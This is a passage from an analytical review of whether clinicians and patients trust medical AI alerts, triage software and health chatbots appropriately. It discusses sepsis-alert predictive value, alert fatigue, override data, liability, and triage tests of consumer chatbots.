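| Heatmaps on mammograms | | | Up from about 66% to 83% | |
| Highlighted words in hotel reviews | No change | Up from 30% to 39% | No clear change | |
| Interactive explanations | | | | No clear change |
| Visible reasoning steps and tools | Up | | | |
| Warning about limits | Inconsistent | | | |
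| Confidence scores, melanoma | No clear change | | | |
| First opinion before the advice | | | | |
| Prompts that force a check | | | | |
| Feedback on accuracy, prostate scans | Down from 3 to 2.5 out of 5 | | | No clear change |
| Withholding mostly wrong predictions | | | | 55%, compared with 50% when shown |

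## Whether laboratory findings hold for alerts and triage in working hospitals

Most of the results so far come from experiments in which clinicians judged a few dozen cases selected by researchers. Disease and software errors were often far more common in these cases than in practice. In a working hospital, most patients do not have the disease the software is meant to detect. An alarm may sound several times for the same patient while the nurse is busy with others. Clinicians may learn the right answer late or never, and a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. A clinician who seems to trust software too much or too little in an experiment may therefore be trusting it the right amount for a hospital, and one whose trust seems right in an experiment may not be.

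### Why good software can raise mostly false alarms

Positive predictive value is the share of a system's alarms that are true. It depends on the software and on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

Suppose software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity checks 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease. It flags 18 of the 20 patients who have it, but also 98 of the 980 who do not. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, or about 16%. In general:

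positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same software gives very different results where the disease is more common.

| Prevalence | True alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Alarms that are true | Unflagged patients who are healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% | 99.8% |
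| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90.0% |

On the ward with 2% prevalence, 98 of the 116 alarms are false, so a nurse who expects most alarms to be false is well calibrated. A nurse who could identify every false alarm would dismiss those 98, an override rate of 84%. A nurse who dismissed 98 alarms at random would have the same override rate but would miss about 15 of the 18 sick patients flagged. The override rate alone therefore cannot show whether a nurse trusts the system too little.

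Prevalence could also explain some of the under-trust found in experiments. A radiologist who has learned at work that most flags are false may also discount them in an experiment where half the scans show disease. This habit may serve the radiologist well at the hospital, but it is a mistake in the experiment. Telling participants the software's sensitivity and specificity would not fully correct this mistake, because neither figure shows how common the disease is among the test cases.

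The absence of an alert can also seem more informative than it is. At 2% prevalence, 99.8% of unflagged patients are healthy, but so are 98% of all patients. A doctor who rarely sees the software miss a case may overestimate how well it detects the disease, because few patients have the disease to begin with.

### What an override can mean

Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many alerts that they become less responsive and begin to miss important ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings, with rates ranging from 49% to 96% across health systems. Wong, Han and colleagues list overridden drug warnings as an example of under-trust, but whether they are depends on how many of the warnings deserved action. At one large academic hospital, staff received an average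 of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which suggests that doctors there would have been right to override most of them. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

Alert fatigue is still a danger, because a doctor who dismisses 92 useless alerts may not read the other eight. To detect it, a hospital would have to check whether staff respond more often to true alerts than to false ones, and whether they respond less often to true alerts as the total number of alerts grows.

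Clinicians can also override an alert without rejecting its advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or about 60%. In 650 of those overrides, they chose as their reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A single high reading is a poor basis for changing someone's medication, so many of these doctors may have taken the alert seriously.

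Acknowledging an alert is equally ambiguous. In an obstetric unit described in *Development and Implementation of an Automated Electronic Maternal Early Warning System (E-MEWS)*, nurses acknowledged more than 99% of 2,643 alerts about women whose condition might be worsening. In 52% of cases, they recorded that the doctor already knew and that treatment was under way, and in only 28% they said they would notify the doctor. Judged by acknowledgements alone, compliance was almost perfect, although about half of the alerts were about problems staff already knew about.

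### Epic's sepsis alerts

The history of Epic's sepsis model shows how much the right level of trust can depend on the version and the hospital. An external validation published in 2021 tested the original version on patients admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives its sensitivity as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%.

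Out of 1,000 such patients, about 70 would have sepsis. The model would flag 180 patients, including only about 23 of those 70. Among the 820 it did not flag, 47 (5.7%) would have sepsis, only slightly below the 7% rate among all patients. Neither an alert nor its absence should have much changed a doctor's estimate of whether a patient had sepsis.

The model may also have relied more on signs that doctors suspected sepsis than on signs of the disease itself. The original version used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture (Mirugwe, 2026, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*). A doctor who is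 already treating a patient for sepsis loses nothing by ignoring an alert about that patient.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied, but most of its alerts were still false. The table uses thresholds at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
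|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the fewest patients with sepsis, but its alerts were right more often than Michigan's because the model falsely flagged about 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 17% in Michigan. If it had falsely flagged patients at Michigan's rate, about 6% of the patients flagged at MetroHealth would have had sepsis. At the same 60% sensitivity, between 7% and 14% of the patients flagged by the original version of the model had sepsis.

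The model looks much worse in the last column of the table than in the one before it, because it produces a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied this difference in 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. They found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, using its highest relevant score, and 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

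The two counts imply very different levels of trust. Sepsis follows about 4% of alerts within eight hours, so a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert is right to expect sepsis after only one in 25. That nurse might seem too sceptical to someone who reads that 14.5% of flagged patients develop sepsis. Both figures come from the general version of the model. Hospitals can adjust it to their own patients, which would probably improve it.

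Hospitals often try to limit repeated alerts by muting them for some hours after the first. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, an eight-hour mute reduced the sepsis model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then suppressed later alerts that would have been correct. Muting can therefore spare nurses some false alarms, but it also makes the absence of an alert a less reliable sign that a patient is not developing sepsis.

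### Alerts that clinicians answered

Staff responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. After clinicians gave feedback, its developers made one version wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that the system generated 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, and the system's sensitivity was 82%.

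Clinicians were probably more willing to respond to alerts that were more often right. But their confirmations cannot show whether they trusted the system too much or too little, because they also decided whether each patient had sepsis. If they wrongly dismissed some true alerts and accepted some false ones, neither mistake would be visible in the 38% figure.

Patients whose clinicians answered TREWS alerts within three hours were less likely to die, by 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms after statistical adjustment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, rates the study at serious risk of bias. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is obviously infected or when the shift has enough staff, and both also affect survival, so faster responses may not fully explain the lower death rate. A study of COMPOSER, the San Diego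 sepsis model, compared death rates before and after the model was introduced instead of comparing fast and slow responders. Deaths fell by 17% in relative terms, though other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

Random assignment gives better evidence that alerts change what clinicians do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* summarises a Thai trial in which 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when clinicians had alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. Clinicians evidently acted on some correct alerts. Testing whether they also acted on false ones would require the same comparison among patients without sepsis, who could receive antibiotics they did not need.

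### When a nurse changes a triage level

Emergency-department triage software recommends an urgency level for every patient, so a nurse cannot just dismiss an alarm. In the American departments described earlier, the nurse can override the software with a more urgent or less urgent level, and the risks differ. Raising a patient's level uses a place that someone else may need, while lowering it makes the patient wait longer. If nurses changed 20% of the levels, the override rate would be the same whether they lowered all of those or raised half and lowered half, but lowering them all would expose more patients to a dangerous delay.

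An override may also reflect information the software does not have. A nurse can see that a man with normal vital signs is grey and sweating, and may raise his triage level while still thinking the software is reliable.

Researchers cannot easily judge afterwards whether the nurse or the software chose the right triage level, because the chosen level affects the patient's care. Suppose the software recommends level 3 and the nurse chooses the more urgent level 2. A doctor sees the patient at once and treats a dangerous heart rhythm, and the patient goes home that evening. If researchers count only patients who needed intensive care or admission as urgent, they will record that the nurse overestimated the urgency, even though the patient may have avoided intensive care because the nurse overruled the software.

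### Remote radiologists and a bleed detector

The head-scan experiment by Gaube and colleagues suggested that doctors lose more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who used software for the same task in their everyday work reading scans remotely for an American network. Only 12 said false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. Twenty-two said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits, and only seven said the software saved them time overall.

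Half of the radiologists trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This looks like extreme under-trust, since software can correct a radiologist's mistake only by disagreeing with them.

But the radiologists may have been right to expect the software to be wrong in most disagreements. Suppose they read 10,000 scans, 500 of which show a bleed. Working alone, they miss 20 bleeds and correctly call 9,405 scans clear. If the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors are independent of theirs, it will flag 18 of the 20 missed bleeds and about 940 of the scans they correctly called clear. Fewer than 2% of the flags that contradict a clear reading will be right. But catching those 18 bleeds is the main reason to use the software as a second check, and a radiologist who dismissed every such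 flag without looking again would miss them all.

Some radiologists ignored the software for reasons unrelated to trust. Seven complained that its results arrived late or were unavailable when they dictated their reports. Twenty said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, an effect researchers would miss if they asked only about trust in the software.

Four of the 65 radiologists, or 6.2%, said they tended to examine a scan less thoroughly when the software called it negative. None of the four specialized in brain imaging, but with so few people this could be chance. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn that this figure does not measure what radiologists actually did, and that people may be reluctant to admit the habit. They may also not notice it. In the English mammogram experiment, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, and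 they probably did not decide to look less carefully. The survey therefore shows that at least a few radiologists are less thorough after a negative result, but it gives no reason to think the others are not.

### When the workflow decides how much to rely on the software

In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial mentioned earlier, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so the radiologists only partly controlled how much the screening relied on the software. A radiologist who distrusted it could still read the image carefully, but a scan with a low score had no second reader.

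*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, without raising more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, reading workload was 44% lower with the software.

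These results are much better evidence about patients than any reader study, because the women came from ordinary screening and the researchers waited to see which cancers had been missed. They do not show that the radiologists trusted the software appropriately, because the radiologists may have accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct advice while screening as a whole still found more cancers.

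The trial supports part of Agarwal and colleagues' argument for dividing work between people and software. But a hospital that divides work this way takes on the risk of trusting the software too much. If the software gives a low score to a cancer that only the second radiologist would have noticed, the cancer is missed because the hospital chose to have low-scoring images read once, not because a clinician relied too much on the software.

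### Software that saved time but did not improve accuracy

Doctors may also have reason to use software that does not make them more accurate. In September 2026, several outlets reported on ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have certified for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases. Half had access to the software and half used their usual resources. The software is on the market, but the cases came from published reports, so the trial is closer to a laboratory experiment than to a test in a hospital.

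| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, before using either | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three, afterwards | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The figures from before the physicians used either aid come from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Both groups improved by about the same amount, with no statistically significant difference in the top-three results, but they clearly differed in time.

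Kremer's team reported substantial over-reliance on the software and little under-reliance. The software alone ranked the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases, and so did the physicians who used it, as one would expect if many of them copied its answer. Copying was still better than diagnosing unaided, because the physicians had ranked the right diagnosis first in 22.2% of cases before using the software. But physicians who copied gave up the chance to do better than the software by combining its answer with their own knowledge.

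Physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Those with the software were on average 39% confident before using it and 57% confident afterwards, exceeding their accuracy by 17 percentage points before and 24 points after. The other group showed the same pattern, so the software was not the only cause. Looking something up seems to have reassured the physicians whether or not it led them to the right answer.

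A doctor on a busy ward who saves almost two minutes on a case can spend them on another patient, which could be a good reason to rely on the software even if it doesn't improve accuracy. But working faster could also leave doctors less time to notice the software's errors, as the pathology experiment with a countdown suggested. The trial did not measure what physicians would do with the time they saved.

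### Liability for following and for overriding

Doctors at work can be sued, unlike doctors in an experiment, and this may affect their reliance on automated systems independently of trust. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, who gave mock jurors two simulated malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed a disease. In one, a patient suffered irreversible brain damage from a bleed, and in the other, a patient died of lung cancer.

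When the AI had flagged disease that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. In both cases, fewer jurors did so when the AI had also found nothing wrong, so a radiologist who misses a bleed faces less legal risk if the software missed it too.

Doctors who follow the software can also be blamed. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that made the software, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect clinicians when AI products harm patients. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

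However, a doctor who rejects a true alarm may leave a patient to die, while one who accepts a false alarm usually orders an unnecessary scan that the patient may never know was unnecessary. Doctors worried about lawsuits therefore have a reason to act on alarms they do not believe. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more "defensive medicine", in which clinicians order extra tests to protect themselves. In hospital records, these tests would look like trust in the software. Among the remote radiologists, 21 of 65 felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the software, although only two trusted it when it disagreed with them.

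In simulated trials, fewer jurors sided against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. The earlier example of 10,000 head scans shows why the error rate matters. The radiologists would be right to dismiss about 940 of the 958 flags on scans they had read as clear, but nobody sues over a correct dismissal. A jury would see only one of the other 18 cases, and without the error rate it might doubt that a careful doctor would have ignored the warning. There are few real precedents to compare with these simulated results.

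Bernstein's group also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk of losing such a case. This would reward doctors for checking the advice, which is better than rewarding them for agreeing with it, but checking takes time that many hospitals hope to save by using the software.

### What hospital records leave out

Field data usually show what the software advised and what the clinician did, but not what the clinician would have done without the advice. Suppose a sepsis alert sounds for 100 patients, and doctors order antibiotics for 40 of them within an hour. The alert changed at most five of those decisions if the doctors had already decided to treat 35 of the 40, but it could have changed 35 if they had planned to treat only five. The records would be the same in both cases, so researchers cannot use them to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance,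 even if they later establish which patients had sepsis.

The timing of orders can partly fill this gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues treated a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate blood test as a sign of suspected sepsis. When they counted only scores from before that order, the new Epic model's AUC fell slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Its true alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the order, depending on the site. The new version therefore seems to do more than repeat what doctors already think. But a doctor may suspect sepsis for hours before ordering anything, and because the alerts were live, some of the orders may have been responses to them.

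Running the software silently avoids the second problem, because alerts that no clinician sees cannot influence decisions. Tuttle and colleagues studied such a period at the Boston hospitals, when the model produced scores but clinicians could not see them. A hospital could use a silent period to measure how often its staff act in time without alerts, then compare this with how often they do so once the alerts are visible. This would show the alerts' average effect on treatment, but not which individual decisions they changed.

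Both of these studies also counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a wrong alert or a wrong dismissal can look correct. If a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert and the patient never receives a culture and antibiotics, the patient does not count as a sepsis case. If an alert instead leads a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient may count as one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that the new model did not create many extra cases of this kind. But their hospitals had all used the older model beforehand, so the earlier rate would already have included any cases that model had created.

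## Whether patients trust automated diagnosis and triage more than they should

A patient who asks a chatbot about stomach pain is less able to catch a mistake than a doctor who receives a sepsis alert. Most patients lack the training to check the advice, and no second reader looks at their case. They may also be deciding whether to seek care at all, and if wrong advice persuades them to stay home, no clinician will be able to correct it.

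*CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' triage advice, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Under-triage means directing patients to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage means directing them to more urgent care. As Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) note in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, under-triage can delay life-saving treatment, while over-triage mainly adds to the demand on health services. Both terms describe errors about urgency, not about trust. Someone who over-trusts an app may stay at home with a heart attack if it under-triages, or spend the night in an emergency department with indigestion if it over-triages.

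How much trust these systems deserve depends heavily on the product. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Symptom checkers were right in 11.5% to 90% of cases, language models in 58% to 76%, and laypeople in 47% to 62%. Following a symptom checker could therefore make a patient's decision much better or much worse, depending on the product, and patients usually have no way of knowing how accurate theirs is.

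### Resistance to medical AI

Early research suggested that patients trusted medical AI too little. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use automated care than human care and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will miss what is unusual about one's own case. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

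Patients may also favour doctors because a doctor's reasoning feels more familiar than an AI's, although they cannot really follow either. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* summarises work by Cadario and colleagues, who found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions but correctly recognise that they do not understand an AI's.

Patients can prefer human doctors without under-trusting machines. In several of these experiments, Longoni's team told participants that the human and the machine were equally accurate, so people who chose the human gave up no accuracy. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined three experiments in which accuracy varied. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference and higher scores favored the machine.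 Average ratings were between 4.6 and 5.3 when the machine was slightly more accurate, and between 5.5 and 6.0 when it was much more accurate. Participants therefore preferred the machine when it was more accurate, though less strongly than they preferred a human with the same advantage in accuracy.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal, and that people weigh this resistance against other considerations. Their reading is compatible with the one they were answering. A preference for humans becomes under-trust when it leads someone to choose a doctor over a more accurate machine, as some people probably do. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* describes an American experiment in which 52.9% chose a human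 doctor and 47.1% an AI clinic. Telling people that the AI was more accurate than specialists raised the odds of choosing it by about half, but many still chose the doctor.

### Belief in wrong answers

People can prefer a human doctor and still trust a chatbot too readily. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from an online health platform, then had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. They sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy using ratings from four physicians. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each read ten questions with answers, without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written each answer.

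| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The last two rows give the most worrying comparison. Participants judged 87% of the inaccurate answers valid, eight percentage points fewer than the accurate ones. In signal detection terms, their discrimination score (d′) was about 0.5, close to the scores of clinicians in several experiments. But these laypeople accepted nearly all the answers, with a threshold (c) of about −1.4, while the clinicians were neutral or cautious about accepting advice. The comparison with clinicians is rough because the laypeople had not answered the questions themselves first and had nothing at stake.

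The comparison with doctors is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The doctors' answers were short forum posts, which participants found harder to understand than GPT-3's. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing their source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's overall, so laypeople who rated the two about equally were not obviously wrong. The "low accuracy" category also included answers that most of the physicians had rated "maybe" accurate, and some of these may have been harmless.

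These findings are compatible with the earlier resistance because Longoni's team measured which provider people would choose, while Shekar's measured whether people believed an answer they had already been given. In a further experiment, Shekar and colleagues assigned source labels to the answers at random, and people trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's. A person who would rather see a doctor may therefore still believe a chatbot when no doctor is available.

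GPT-3 is now very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not show that laypeople have become better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

### Wrong decisions that have nothing to do with trust

When someone uses a chatbot and makes the wrong decision, it is a case of under-trust only if they rejected good advice. The chatbot may instead have erred, or the person may have described the symptoms badly.

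Suppose 100 people with a medical emergency each consult a chatbot. Twenty leave out an important symptom and get advice to wait. Another ten describe everything properly but get the same advice. The remaining 70 get advice to go to hospital, but 14 of them stay at home anyway. If the first 30 all follow their advice, 44 people make the wrong decision. Greater trust could help only the 14 who trusted the chatbot too little, because the other 30 already followed its advice.

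In a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when working alone. When 1,298 members of the public used the same models to work through scenarios, they identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures.

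The models' errors on fully described cases explain only about five percentage points of the users' failures. The other 60 points could come from users who left out symptoms or who received the right answer but did not adopt it. These two figures do not show how much each cause contributed, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to under-trust. Repeating the study with newer models would show whether they are better at getting the necessary information from people.

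### Vague descriptions and missing questions

A good doctor asks about what the patient leaves out, so a poor description is not only the patient's fault. Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models also ask. In July 2026 they ran four invented cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, picking models that resembled the companies' consumer chatbots. Each case began with a vague message that made the problem seem minor, and the important facts came later.

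One patient wrote, "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning." The patient had diabetes, had skipped an insulin injection and was breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood that can kill within days. In their first replies, all three models gave advice about food poisoning or dehydration and listed warning signs, but none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines.

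Across the four cases and three models, nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, none gave advice that early, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines straight away. Without the instruction, the models did better once they had more information, correcting the patient's dangerous plans, such as going to sleep, eight times out of nine.

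A patient who stopped reading after the advice about bland food would have trusted the chatbot too much, but reading on and mentioning the insulin would probably have led to much better advice. The experiment had no real patients, so it shows only how the models responded to scripted messages. Its four hand-picked cases also cannot show how often this happens.

### What people did with a symptom checker's advice

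*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating trust because the researchers entered the symptoms into the tools themselves, so no participant could get bad advice by describing them poorly. Each of 600 laypeople in Germany read one description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either the symptom checker Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again.

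| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Cases for a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada helped mainly by showing people which problems they could treat at home. By contrast, of the 50 people who changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose a more urgent level of care. The improvements in identifying emergencies were not statistically significant with either system.

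People still followed Ada less than they should have. Ada gave the right advice on 19 of the 27 cases, so always following it would have led to the correct decision about 70% of the time, compared with 64.5% for participants. Nearly three-quarters of participants kept their first answer.

With Ada, participants accepted 37% of the advice that would have corrected them (equivalent to relative AI reliance, or RAIR) and resisted 72% of the advice that would have misled them (equivalent to relative self-reliance, or RSR). This looks similar to the caution of many clinicians, but the counts behind the paper's reliance figures conflict with its other numbers. The 37% is based on 170 people who were wrong at first and received correct advice, but the accuracy figures imply that only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first. For ChatGPT, the paper gives a RAIR of 57%, but the counts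 printed beside it are 38 out of 52, which is 73%. The accuracy figures in the table are therefore safer evidence.

Interviews with another 24 people suggest that laypeople respond differently from clinicians when a system contradicts them. Clinicians in the image-reading experiments mostly kept their first answer, but some of the laypeople became confused or alarmed and decided to see a doctor quickly, even when they had first thought the problem minor. This reaction is hard to classify as trust or distrust, since they neither accepted nor dismissed the system's assessment. Their decision is also often sensible, because a doctor, unlike a chatbot, can examine them.

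The survey took place in March 2024, so its ChatGPT results come from a version at least that old. Most later tests of newer models have evaluated the advice without studying what people do with it.

### Consumer chatbots and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions with different details, such as the patient's race and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. For each version, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

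ChatGPT Health under-triaged the clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home, though it sent none of them to an emergency department. No patients took part and the case descriptions were complete, so these errors came from the system alone, not from patients leaving out symptoms or rejecting good advice.

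The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to only four case descriptions, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned asthma. In another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged the patient.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI does not offer it in their region. They varied whether the case used the original wording or sounded like a patient's message, and whether the model had to answer with a single level of urgency or could write freely.

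| Wording of the four emergency cases | Model chose a level | Model wrote freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% under-triaged | 35% under-triaged |
| Patient-style message | 21% under-triaged | 50% under-triaged |

The 50% figure makes the models' written answers look more dangerous than they were. All the answers counted as under-triage recommended seeing a doctor soon, and many added conditional advice. For ketoacidosis, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. These answers counted as one level too low because their main recommendation was to be seen that day.

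Advice like this is hard for both researchers and patients to use. A patient who owns a ketone meter and follows every step may be safe, but one who remembers only "get seen today" may book an afternoon appointment while their condition gets worse. These tests can't show whether patients trust the chatbot too much, because that depends on which part of the answer they act on, and nobody in the tests acted on the advice.

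Doctors also disagree about the right answers. Ramaswamy's team considers the asthma case an emergency that no experienced clinician would delay treating. A physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought the patient could reasonably be seen soon without going straight to the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of ChatGPT Health's reported failures on emergencies were defensible.

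Other models err towards caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 42% to 46% of the 112 cases. Most of their errors were recommendations for care that was too urgent. A patient would therefore be right to doubt many of such a chatbot's warnings but take its reassurance seriously.

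### Warnings about a chatbot's limits

Developers could try to prevent over-trust by telling users what a chatbot should not do. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*. They had 768 college students read descriptions of an imaginary university chatbot that offered support with stress, sleep and similar problems. Some descriptions included an assurance that the chatbot would protect users' data. Some included a warning that it could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that users in severe distress should contact a professional. The students then rated a series of statements from 1 to 5.

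| Average rating | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Calibrated trust" | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Risk of relying on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

The warning made students expect to rely on the chatbot less and seek professional help more. This is encouraging, but some students may have been repeating the advice, since the warning told them to contact a professional if their distress became severe and the questionnaire then asked whether they would. None of them used the chatbot, so we don't know whether a student in distress would remember the warning after an hour of sympathetic conversation.

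The "calibrated trust" score has the same weakness as Rehman's questionnaire, because the imaginary chatbot had no track record to compare with the students' trust. The privacy assurance raised the score slightly more than the warning did, although it gave students no information about the quality of the chatbot's advice. The experiment therefore shows that warnings can change people's stated intentions, but not that they bring trust closer to what a chatbot can do. It was also uncertain whether a warning about software for skin lesions brought lay users' trust closer to what that software could do.

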